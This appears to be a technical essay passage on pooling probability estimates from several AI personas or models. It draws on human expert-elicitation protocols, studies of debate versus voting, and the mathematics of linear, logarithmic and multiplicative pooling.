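The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a form in which experts receive briefing material and each privately writes down a probability with reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the answers agree, where they differ and the reasons for any outliers. The experts then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Answering privately first prevents *anchoring*, in which people's estimates are pulled toward a number they have already seen. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to senior colleagues, and written reasons let them respond to an argument rather than to the number of people who hold a view. A three-round study typically takes three to four months.

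The *nominal group technique* fits into a single meeting, and people mostly use it to generate ideas or set priorities. Participants write down their ideas in silence, then read them out in turn while a facilitator lists them without comment. They discuss the list only to clarify it, then rank the items privately, and the facilitator adds up the rankings. The silent start and the turn-taking stop talkative people from setting the agenda and stop the group from judging the first idea before hearing the others.

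*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. For quantities, experts also state how sure they are that the truth lies between their bounds, which reduces overconfidence. The guide recommends withholding background data until this round is over, since people anchor on that too. The experts then see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss them without trying to agree. They share evidence and check whether everyone has understood the question the same way. Each then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst takes the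 arithmetic mean of these second estimates.

In the guide's worked example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one estimated 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. The discussion clearly helped, although using the median would have given an answer of at most 0.5 even before it.

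In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people in eight groups answered 14 questions about the reef, and the correct answers became known later. On an error measure where lower is better, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group average scored 0.032. After discussion and revision, the group figure fell to 0.027. Averaging reduced error about twice as much as discussion and revision did. No group revised its answers without a discussion, so some of the second improvement may come from thinking about the questions twice.

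The *Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, or SHELF, combines experts' judgements through agreement instead of averaging. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. Experts train on a practice problem, declare their interests and sources of evidence, and privately give bounds, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers, and the group discusses the curves. Because the experts may never share one belief, the facilitator asks what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after seeing all their evidence and hearing the whole discussion. Experts can answer without giving up their own views, which makes it easier to set aside personal investment and friction.

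Williams and colleagues tried SHELF on three specialists who were helping to plan a clinical trial for motor neurone disease. It scored better than both an equal-weight average and an average with weights based on test questions. This is weak evidence about which method is better in general, because it comes from one workshop with only three people, two of whom had helped write the trial's grant application.

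### Which of these errors occur among personas

Anchoring occurs among personas when they share a *context*, the text a model reads before it writes its next word. If the third persona answers after the first two in the same conversation, its input includes their numbers. Separate contexts remove this influence completely, because separate calls to a model have no other way to influence each other. A number in the shared prompt, such as last year's figure, can still anchor every persona.

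IDEA's remedy, withholding background data in the first round, does more harm than good for a model that needs the data. On 64 prediction-market questions, the system in *AIA Forecaster* had a Brier score of 0.10 with access to search and 0.36 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

Personas have no careers to protect, so they have no vested interests to declare, but the question about sources in SHELF's declarations is still worth keeping because it shows whether three personas all rely on one news article. A label such as "Nobel laureate" on a persona's answer could plausibly lend weight to a poor argument, because the other personas read the label too. In the Delphi panels that Lorenz and Fritz built from personas of one model, a mediating model summarizes the arguments without attributing them to anyone, and a designer can easily do the same.

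People and models are both prone to overconfidence. Lorenz and Fritz asked each persona for an estimate and a plausible range, and the ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompt didn't specify a target rate, so these results can't be compared with an exact figure, but the ranges on the benchmark with the lowest rate were too narrow to call plausible because they missed the true value more than half the time.

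Models can misunderstand questions too, and their misreadings are harder to notice. Human experts who read a question differently give different answers, and their discussion shows why. Personas of one model probably share the same misreading and so agree with one another. Lorenz and Fritz found such a case because they had human answers to compare with. Their panels differed systematically from human experts on a ransomware scenario. They used the written reasons to trace the difference to an unclear condition in the question, and clearer wording gave consistent estimates.

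The largest difference is that experts benefit from talking because they know different things, whereas personas of one model have the same training and usually the same documents. The personas can exchange reasoning but have few facts to pool. Agents that search separately are an exception, since each can find something the others missed. None of the protocols corrects a bias that everybody on the panel shares. Organizers of human panels try to avoid shared biases by recruiting people with different backgrounds, and the nearest equivalent for a designer is to use several different models.

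### A procedure for a model

The useful steps of the human protocols translate into the following procedure for probabilities:

1. Fix the question, the answer options and the pooling rule in advance. Have a separate call to the model list ways to misread the question, and reword it if necessary.
2. Give each persona its own context, containing the question, the evidence and the persona's description. Ask for reasons, then the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best estimate.
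3. Store these first answers.
4. Write one summary of the arguments for higher and lower values, without persona names.
5. Show each persona its own first answer and the summary, again in a separate context, and ask for a revised estimate. State that keeping the first answer is acceptable.
6. Apply the pooling rule to the revised answers, and also to the stored ones.

The stored answers let the designer check whether the exchange between personas improved the estimates. If the revised estimates lie closer together but score no better on questions with known outcomes, the exchange has increased agreement without adding information. The spread between personas then understates the real uncertainty, and the designer should drop steps 4 and 5.

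Many people ask for all the perspectives in one prompt, such as "answer as an economist, a historian and an engineer, then give a combined probability". This takes one call instead of several. But the historian's number then depends on the economist's, and the model may space the three numbers to look varied. The model also generates the combined probability as text rather than calculating it with a pooling rule. A designer can test for both problems by reversing the order of the personas to see whether their numbers change, and by comparing the combined probability with the average of the three. In the proof-checking study from the first section, separate prompts also worked better than one long prompt.

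On the other hand, a single pass makes good use of a small token budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and several kinds of team the same total number of *thinking tokens*, the word fragments a model writes while reasoning before it answers. The questions required combining several facts. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over four models and two question sets. The role team split the budget equally among two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic, and an aggregator combined their work. In the ensemble, a judge picked one of several independent answers.

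| Thinking tokens | One agent | Role team | Debate | Ensemble with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

At 1,000 tokens the single agent is clearly ahead, probably because each member of a team has too few tokens to finish its reasoning. At 5,000 tokens and above, the difference nearly disappears. The exception at 100 tokens means little, since Tran and Kiela found that no system reasons usefully with so few.

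Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument. The messages agents send one another are computed from the context, so by a theorem of information theory they can't contain more information about the answer than the context itself. The theorem concerns a perfect reader of the context, but actual models read it imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team working in sequence beat the single agent. The theorem also doesn't account for the random errors that averaging reduces. And a single pass returns only one answer, so it can't show how far the perspectives differ.

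### Exchanging reasons about forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested the exchange step on 202 yes/no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In groups of three, each member answered a question independently, then read all three forecasts with their reasons and updated its own. The group's forecast was the median of the three updated forecasts. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of the time, while others had three copies of one of them. In half the conditions all members had the same background information, and in the other half each had a different part of it. They scored the forecasts by log loss, another name for the log score, where lower is better.

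| Group | Before exchange | After exchange | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, shared information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models, divided information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, shared information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, divided information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

After the exchange, different models improved by about 4%, but copies of one model did not improve. The p-value of 0.017 overstates the evidence for the improvement because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for their number. The usual adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. The exchange also doubled the number of calls, so a fair comparison would have drawn two independent forecasts from each model and pooled all six.

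Dividing the information made almost no difference to the value of the exchange, even though each member then had something to tell the others. This was apparently because the information was of little use. Models that received it forecast no more accurately in the first round than models that received none. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when agents hold useful facts. The table shows that, before any exchange, groups of different models already scored 0.024 to 0.042 better than groups of copies. That advantage was at least as large as the improvement from the exchange.

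*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found a clearer benefit with three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs, then chatted briefly to try to reach a consensus. The average of a group's three first estimates had a squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.164 for its consensus. Models that saw only each other's numbers improved less, so the arguments seem to have helped. Discussion also improved ratings of 100 conference papers and forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup. Groups made up of copies of one model again gained nothing.

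That study also asked each model for a private estimate after the chat. In the jar task, these estimates were at least as accurate as the consensus for all 14 pictures, which supports the private revision in IDEA. But for 82 of the 100 papers, the models repeated the agreed rating. A private revision adds little if the consensus is in the context, which is a reason to show personas a summary of arguments instead of a negotiated number.

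### Debate compared with voting

Much more research concerns questions with a right answer, where the exchange goes by the name of *debate* and the alternative is a majority vote over independent answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) contains a theorem on why debate might add nothing to the vote. It treats an agent's belief as a collection of counts, like coloured balls in an urn. Suppose α of an agent's A balls stand for the right answer, so that its belief in that answer is α/A. It reads n answers from other agents and adds a ball for each. If the others hold the same beliefs, each of their answers is right with probability α/A, and the agent's expected new belief is

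$$\frac{\alpha + n\,\alpha/A}{A+n} = \frac{\alpha}{A}$$

Individual beliefs move up or down but stay the same on average, which makes the process a martingale. This result assumes that agents count answers without judging them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate can beat the majority vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the average belief in the right answer rises if agents attach confidence scores to their answers and those scores are generally higher for right answers. More varied first answers also help, by raising the chance of success before the debate begins.

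Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into a count that a designer can make from stored runs. Debate gains a question when it brings out a right answer that only a minority had given, or produces one that nobody had given. It loses a question when it overturns a correct vote. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, a minority has the right answer on another 15, and nobody has it on the last 15. If debate gets 6 of the minority's 15 and 1 of the last 15 right, but overturns 4 of the 70 correct votes, it gains 3 questions overall. A high number of overturned correct votes is the clearest sign that a system would do better to vote.

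In their model, checking an argument is worth a certain number of extra votes. If three agents answer B, two answer A, and the model had no initial preference, A wins only if checking the arguments favours it by the equivalent of more than one vote. Personas that can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one will therefore follow the majority, and a vote would have given the same result for less money.

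Experiments that give debate and voting the same number of model responses mostly favour voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models, comparing a three-round debate among three agents with a majority vote over nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on tasks that weren't too easy. Debate scored 91.2% on school mathematics, compared with 91.0% for the vote, 76.5% compared with 76.8% on academic questions, and 78.3% compared with 80.6% on common-sense questions. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, mainly because the agents reread one another's answers. Debates among three different models scored about one point lower than votes over the same models.

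Zhao and colleagues report the opposite for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. A vote over twenty independent answers averaged 71.6% across eight sets of questions, and ordinary debate averaged 74.8%. Most of the gap comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, debate averages 78.3% and the vote 77.5%. An older Qwen model gained nothing from debate. These results suggest that debate can help a model with particular blind spots, but they don't justify using it by default.

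Ferreira and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit of debate comes from the first exchange. In a subset of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds, so the procedure above stops after one exchange.

Their results on personas are less encouraging. Giving the debating agents three nearly identical personas lowered scores by 4 to 7 points compared with debate without personas. Very different personas recovered only part of the loss. However, the personas were deliberately odd, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and the drop was smaller for more capable models. A current large model playing an economist may therefore lose little or nothing. A designer can check this by running the panel once with an empty persona description.

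Long exchanges also cause a technical failure that looks like bad judgment. If the transcript fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle, the model returns an empty answer and the scoring program marks it wrong. In one of Ferreira and colleagues' comparisons, debate scored 1.84 points below the vote. When they reran the affected cases with larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. Anyone who runs several rounds should count the empty answers before drawing conclusions about the method.

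### A model as the aggregator

The last step can be another model call instead of a formula. The model reads all the forecasts and writes a final one, a role that resembles SHELF's impartial observer. *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, compares several versions of this step with plain averaging. The system ran ten agents on each question in a set from the public benchmark ForecastBench.

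| How the system reached its answer | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast drawn at random | 0.1182 and 0.1199 in two draws |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model merges the ten | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, recalibrated | 0.1076 |
| Supervisor's answer, recalibrated (the full system) | 0.1076 |

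The merging model had the reasons behind all ten forecasts but still did worse than the mean. The Bridgewater team read its reasoning and found that it gave outliers too much weight. Evidently, a vivid argument for an unusual number can sway a model that can't check it. Picking a single forecast did even worse because it loses the benefit of averaging.

Unlike the merging model, the supervisor can add evidence that none of the ten agents had. It lists the points on which the agents disagree, then runs its own searches, for example to look up a base rate or check a claim. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system adopts the new forecast only if confidence is high and otherwise keeps the mean.

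The supervisor's advantage over the mean is only 0.0015. By comparison, the two random draws of single forecasts differ by 0.0017, although single forecasts vary more than averages do. The last step, recalibration, corrects overly cautious forecasts by using a fixed formula to move each one away from 50%. Recalibrating the plain mean improved the score by 0.0064, about four times the supervisor's gain.

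The recalibrated mean also ties with the full system to four decimal places. The report describes a significant improvement from the supervisor, but on this benchmark the improvement disappears once both versions are recalibrated. A designer with a limited budget can leave the supervisor out and lose little, at least on questions like these. A designer who does let a model merge the forecasts should log the plain mean next to the model's answer. If the merged number is repeatedly close to the most extreme forecast, the model is probably making the same mistake as Bridgewater's.

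## Averaging or multiplying: what the perspectives know

The choice between averaging and multiplying the perspectives' reports depends mainly on what each perspective knew that the others didn't. Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, asks what a group should believe if every member gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%. If they all have the same information, 70% is a reasonable answer. If each has separate information, the answer depends on the prior. If two members started from 50%, each has found evidence for the hypothesis, and their combined evidence justifies about 84%. If they started from 90%, each has found evidence against it, and together they should go down to about 38%.

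### Shared and private information

Dietrich and List choose between the rules by comparing two extreme cases. In one, all perspectives have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. In the other, they share a prior and some fixed background information, but everything else they know is private evidence, which each has used to update the prior.

When the perspectives share the same information, unanimity preservation is compelling, because if they all draw the same conclusion from it, there is no reason for the pooled opinion to differ. External Bayesianity is compelling too, because new evidence reaches all of them and the result shouldn't depend on whether the update comes before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool has both properties, so Dietrich and List recommend it here.

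The reasons for both axioms no longer apply when the information is private. Perspectives that agree on a number may have separate grounds for it, so the pooled number should be allowed to differ, as in the 70% example. If every report shifts by the same amount, the group has received several separate, equally strong pieces of evidence, and updating the pooled opinion once, as external Bayesianity requires, would count only one of them.

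People rarely have exactly the same information. Dietrich points out in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that even two people who watch the same car arrive see it from slightly different angles. But two personas can receive exactly the same text, so they normally share all their information unless the designer arranges otherwise.

### Why private information leads to multiplication

For private information, Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with *individualwise Bayesianity*. It requires the result to be the same whether one perspective updates on some evidence before pooling or the pool updates on that evidence afterwards. In a persona system, a document should have the same effect whether one persona reads it before the designer combines the answers or the designer updates the combined answer on it.

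Only multiplicative pools satisfy this axiom, and the proof is short. A multiplicative pool has the form

$$P(x) = c\,g(x)\,P_1(x)\cdots P_n(x)$$

where g is a fixed function. If one perspective updates, its report gains the likelihood L(x) as a factor. The product then also gains L(x) exactly once, just as it would if the designer updated the pool.

Conversely, suppose a rule satisfies the axiom and no report contains a zero. Let g be the rule's output when every perspective reports the uniform distribution. Updating a uniform distribution on evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to P₁ gives P₁. So if the first report changes to P₁ and the rest stay uniform, the output must be, by the axiom, g × P₁, rescaled. Changing the second report to P₂ multiplies the output by P₂, and once all n reports have changed, the output is g × P₁ × … × Pₙ, again rescaled.

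The designer still has to choose g. If nobody has private evidence, everybody reports the prior p, and the pool should also return p, so g must be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹. This is the division by the shared prior in the multiplicative pool's formula.

### Multiplying odds

For a yes/no question, the same result follows from Bayes' rule in *odds*, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the answer is "yes" divided by how probable it is if the answer is "no". If the prior odds are o₀ and two perspectives have evidence with likelihood ratios λ₁ and λ₂, they report odds of o₁ = o₀λ₁ and o₂ = o₀λ₂. Somebody who had both pieces of evidence would arrive at

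$$o_0\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = \frac{o_1\,o_2}{o_0}$$

This step assumes conditional independence, meaning that for someone who already knows the true answer, one perspective's evidence doesn't help predict the other's. Dietrich explains why the evidence needn't be independent for someone who doesn't know the answer. For example, two jurors' observations of suspicious behaviour will tend to occur together simply because the defendant is guilty.

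A report of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. A prior of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, so two reports of 0.8 combine to odds of 16, a probability of 0.94. The calculation requires only the probability before and after each perspective saw the evidence, not the evidence itself.

With any prior other than 0.5, a plain product counts the prior twice. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and neither persona finds anything useful, so both report 0.3. The combined answer should still be 0.3, but the plain product gives 0.16. Dividing by the prior odds restores 0.3. Tammet and colleagues write that the plain product is too high at a prior of 0.3, but by their own formula it is too low there and too high only for priors above 0.5.

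Personas may also start from different priors. Dietrich and List suggest combining the priors with a logarithmic pool, because all the personas formed them from the same background information, and then multiplying the result by the change each persona made to its own prior.

### The case for "upco" and its limits

Philosophers call the plain product "upco", from "updating on the credences of others", the title of a 2016 paper by Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn, Hitchcock and Velasco. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) defend it with an argument about order. A reader thinks candidate X has a 40% chance of winning, then reads a columnist who says 80%. Upco moves the reader to 73%, while averaging gives 60%. The reader also has to adjust related beliefs, such as those about candidate Y in another district. The standard method, Jeffrey conditionalization, keeps Y's chances if X wins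 and Y's chances if X loses the same, and changes only the weights on those two possibilities. If another columnist later gives Y a 60% chance, the reader's final beliefs shouldn't depend on which column came first.

In their numerical example, the reader starts with a 30% chance that both candidates win, 10% that only X wins, 20% that only Y wins and 40% that neither does. Under upco, the reader ends with a 72% chance that Y wins, whichever column comes first. Under averaging, that chance is 59% if the column about Y comes second and 63% if it comes first. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always passes this test and also meets four conditions: it treats both opinions alike, it has no sudden jumps, a higher opinion raises the result when the other opinion is 0.5, and two opinions of 0.5 give 0.5.

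The last condition assumes an even prior. If the prior was 0.2 and two people with private evidence both now say 0.5, each has found evidence for the event, and the corrected product is 0.8. Dietrich and List accept a similar condition only when the perspectives have no shared background information. Pettigrew and Weisberg limit their argument to people who are equally competent and well informed, and they don't claim that one rule suits every purpose.

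A more serious problem for persona systems is that upco uses only the two reported probabilities. It turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.94 even if both columnists relied on the same poll. Order independence doesn't prevent this double counting, which can happen whichever report comes first.

The abstract of *Updating on the evidence of others* describes upco, for opinions about objective chances, as adding the other person's evidence to one's own. Tammet and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg. Two test runs estimate how often a model fails at a kind of task. One has 12 failures in 20 tasks and the other 18 in 20, and each produces a probability distribution over the failure rate. Multiplying the distributions gives the same result as a single run with 30 failures in 40 tasks, which is right if the runs used different tasks. The logarithmic pool gives the result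 of a run with 15 failures in 20, which is the more cautious choice if the tasks may overlap.

### When each rule is exactly right

Tammet and colleagues start by specifying how two numbers come about, then calculate the true probability and check which formula returns it. For 0.3 and 0.8, the answers range from 0.55 to 1.

| What the two numbers mean | Exact rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities under two equally likely readings of the question | Linear pool | 0.55 |
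| Reports that double the log-odds their separate evidence justifies, even prior | Logarithmic pool | 0.57 |
| Reports from separate evidence, even prior | Multiplicative pool | 0.63 |
| Chances of success for two attempts, where the stronger succeeds whenever the weaker does | The larger number | 0.80 |
| Chances of success for two independent attempts | 1 minus the chance that both fail | 0.86 |
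| Chances of success for two attempts that fail together as rarely as possible | The sum, up to 1 | 1.00 |

The last three rows concern the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, for example that at least one of two computer programs passes a test. None of the three pools gives this probability.

In their example for the linear pool, a question mentions "Cambridge" without saying whether it means the English or the American city. A claim has a probability of 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other, so if both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.55. Dietrich and List say that linear pooling can be justified only on procedural grounds, such as fairness, not evidential ones. This is compatible with the Cambridge example because the two probabilities there aren't competing opinions about the same claim. If personas disagree because they read an ambiguous question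 differently, averaging is correct.

When both reports' log-odds are doubled, the logarithmic pool is exact because it halves each report's log-odds before adding them, which cancels the exaggeration. It is also exact when both reports are calibrated and use the same evidence and prior, but the linear pool is too, because the reports are identical.

Some systems collect strengths of evidence for and against a claim instead of probabilities. Tammet and colleagues show that a strength of 0.8 for and 0.3 against can also lead to several answers:

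- If separate searches look for supporting and opposing evidence, the chance of finding support and no opposition is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.
- If each objection refutes one particular supporting item, the chance that some support survives is 0.71.
- If the two sides can't both have decisive evidence, the claim has a probability of at least 0.74, or 0.83 if the remaining uncertainty is split evenly.
- Subtracting one strength from the other gives 0.50, which isn't exact in any of these situations.

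Lines of reasoning can also share a premise. Suppose two arguments share a premise with a probability of 0.9, and each also needs a separate premise with a probability of 0.8. Each argument holds with a probability of 0.72. Treating them as independent would put the chance that at least one holds at 0.92, but the correct figure is 0.86, because both fail if the shared premise is false. If the amount of overlap is known only roughly, the system can choose a value between the results for full overlap (0.72) and independence (0.92). With three or more arguments, it needs to record which premises each one uses, because combining the arguments two at a time loses that information.

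### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues then simulated at least 100,000 questions for each situation and measured how much worse each rule scored than the true probability. The table gives this loss in bits per question, using the log score with base-2 logarithms. The last column shows the loss for a forecaster who always answers 0.5.

| Situation | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative | Always 0.5 |
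|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative readings | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Separate evidence, even prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

These losses accumulate. When the evidence is separate, a gambler who bets on the averaged forecasts has, after 100 bets, about 1/478 as much money as one who multiplies them. Forgetting to correct for a prior of 0.3 loses 0.056 bits per question.

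Multiplying alternative readings is a worse mistake than averaging separate evidence. Averaging separate evidence wastes about a fifth of its value, but the forecasts are still far better than a constant 0.5, whereas multiplying alternative readings produces forecasts worse than that constant. The logarithmic pool has the smallest maximum loss of the three rules, so it is a sensible default for a designer who doesn't know which situation applies. These results come from simulations with known mechanisms, so they can't show which mechanism real personas follow.

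A benchmark that counts only correct yes/no answers wouldn't reveal any of these losses, because all three rules would score the same. Suppose a system pools two reported probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and answers "yes" whenever the result is above 0.5. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p₁ + p₂ > 1. The plain product exceeds 0.5 when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to the same condition. The logarithmic pool compares the square roots of the same two products, so it also gives the same answer.

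The proof covers two reports and an even prior. With three reports of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, the linear pool gives 0.46, the logarithmic pool 0.65 and the plain product 0.86. The logarithmic pool and the plain product always fall on the same side of 0.5, because the first averages the log-odds and the second adds them. Correcting for a prior can change the decision even with two reports. If both reports are 0.4 and the prior is 0.2, the average is 0.4 but the corrected product is 0.64.

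The rules also lead to different decisions at other thresholds. Suppose a human review costs a fifth of the damage a fault would do, so a system sends an answer to a reviewer when the probability of a fault is above 0.2. When the perspectives had separate evidence, the avoidable cost per answer in the simulation was 0.165 of that damage for multiplying and 0.182 for averaging.

### How much personas share

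Because personas of one model have so much in common, their agreement is weak evidence. Several recent studies measure how weak by checking whether errors occur together. If the errors of N perspectives are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is the same as for

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent perspectives. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand personas are worth no more than two independent ones.

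Errors are most correlated between repeated samples from the same model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. Samples from one model varied independently around its typical answer to each question, but that typical answer was wrong. On three other data sets, the correlations were 0.73 to 0.91 for the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 for different models.

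*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) directly measures how strongly different personas' errors correlate. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a text supported a claim. One played a skeptic looking for contradictions, one an advocate willing to accept paraphrases, and one a domain expert checking that the evidence covered every part of the claim. The advocate's and expert's errors correlated at 0.86, the skeptic's and expert's at 0.65, and the skeptic's and advocate's at 0.52. The personas debated for two rounds, and Ji doesn't say which round the errors come from, so the debate may have caused some of the correlation. The skeptic's errors probably differ because its prompt makes it quicker to reject claims. This can correct a panel that accepts too many claims, but it gives the panel no new evidence.

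Three more studies measured panels of models acting as judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations to check product data, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges on about 1,000 items, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten open-weight models choose the better of two responses. In the table, the effective number for Ji's personas uses the average of the three correlations.

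| Study | Perspectives | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 samples of one model | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Ji | 3 personas of one model | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 judges | 0.206 | 3.51 |

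The tasks differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but none of the panels was worth as much as four independent perspectives. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If thirty samples of one model all gave a probability of 0.8, the plain product of their odds would be about a billion billion to one, on evidence worth little more than one report.

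Rewording the prompt does little to reduce shared errors. *SynthAVE* found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and concluded that changing the prompt adds little compared with changing the family. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which reports on a mathematics competition, rejected giving each sample a different problem-solving strategy as a way to fix shared errors.

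Using different models helps more, but they still share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found that more accurate models had more similar errors. A designer who replaces weak models with strong ones may therefore get better individual answers but less benefit from combining them.

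### Giving each persona something to know

A designer who wants to multiply should give each persona different documents or tools. The personas will still share the model's training and the common part of the prompt. Dietrich's formula can account for this overlap because it defines the prior as the belief based on all shared information. The designer can estimate that prior with a baseline call that includes the question and the shared material but none of the separate documents.

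Suppose the baseline answer is 0.6. A persona that also reads a court filing gives 0.75, and another that also reads financial accounts gives 0.8. The baseline odds are 1.5, and the personas' odds are 3 and 4. Multiplying the personas' odds and dividing by the baseline odds gives 3 × 4 / 1.5 = 8, a probability of 0.89. Without the division, the result would be 0.92, and averaging the two personas' probabilities would give 0.775. If the filing and the accounts both repeat the same press release, 0.89 is too high, and the baseline call should include the press release.

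Tammet and colleagues show why a fixed discount can't replace this step. They simulated pairs of reports that each used one shared and one separate observation, and multiplied the log-odds of both reports by the same factor. Even the best factor lost 0.044 bits per question, because the right adjustment depended on what the shared observation was.

The baseline has to be accurate, because with n personas the formula divides by it n − 1 times. Suppose the model's probability without any separate documents is 0.55, and ten personas read useless documents and all report 0.55. With a baseline of 0.55 the pool correctly returns 0.55, but with a baseline of 0.50 it returns 0.88. Averaging the baseline over many calls is therefore worthwhile, as is using the logarithmic pool if the baseline remains uncertain. The correction also can't remove mistakes that personas share in reading their separate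 documents.

Multiplying the probability distributions of different models has some experimental support. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, estimated a calibrated distribution for each of five small models and multiplied them. This got an average of 76.3% right across six sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with 71.7% for a majority vote. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights would be exactly as accurate, because it ranks the options in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show that multiplying is better. Zhang and colleagues warn that the product is overconfident when the models' knowledge overlaps, and for copies of one model they use a single distribution without multiplying.

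Even without known outcomes, a designer can check for double counting by running every persona twice on the same documents and pooling all the answers. The second run adds no evidence, so if the pooled probability moves clearly further from the baseline, the rule is counting repetition as evidence. When outcomes are known, the designer should first check that each persona's forecasts are calibrated, because overly cautious personas make the average too cautious, just as separate evidence does. If the personas are calibrated and events with an average forecast of 0.8 happen 90% of the time, the personas have separate information that averaging loses. If events with a multiplied forecast of 0.95 happen only 80% of the time, the personas share more information than the designer assumed.

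## Setting the weights

The linear and logarithmic pools both need a weight for each perspective. Equal weights are the natural default because they require no data. Unequal weights make sense when some perspectives are more accurate than others, or when some are near-copies of each other and would together have too much influence.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to turn accuracy into weights is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s for panels of human experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say it treats experts as statistical hypotheses, meaning that an expert's stated probabilities can fail a test against data. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain the procedure in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*.

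The analyst first writes *seed questions*, which are questions from the experts' field that the experts can't already answer but the analyst can or soon will. For example, experts forecasting the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030 might first estimate recent figures that the World Health Organization is about to publish. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, while Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15.

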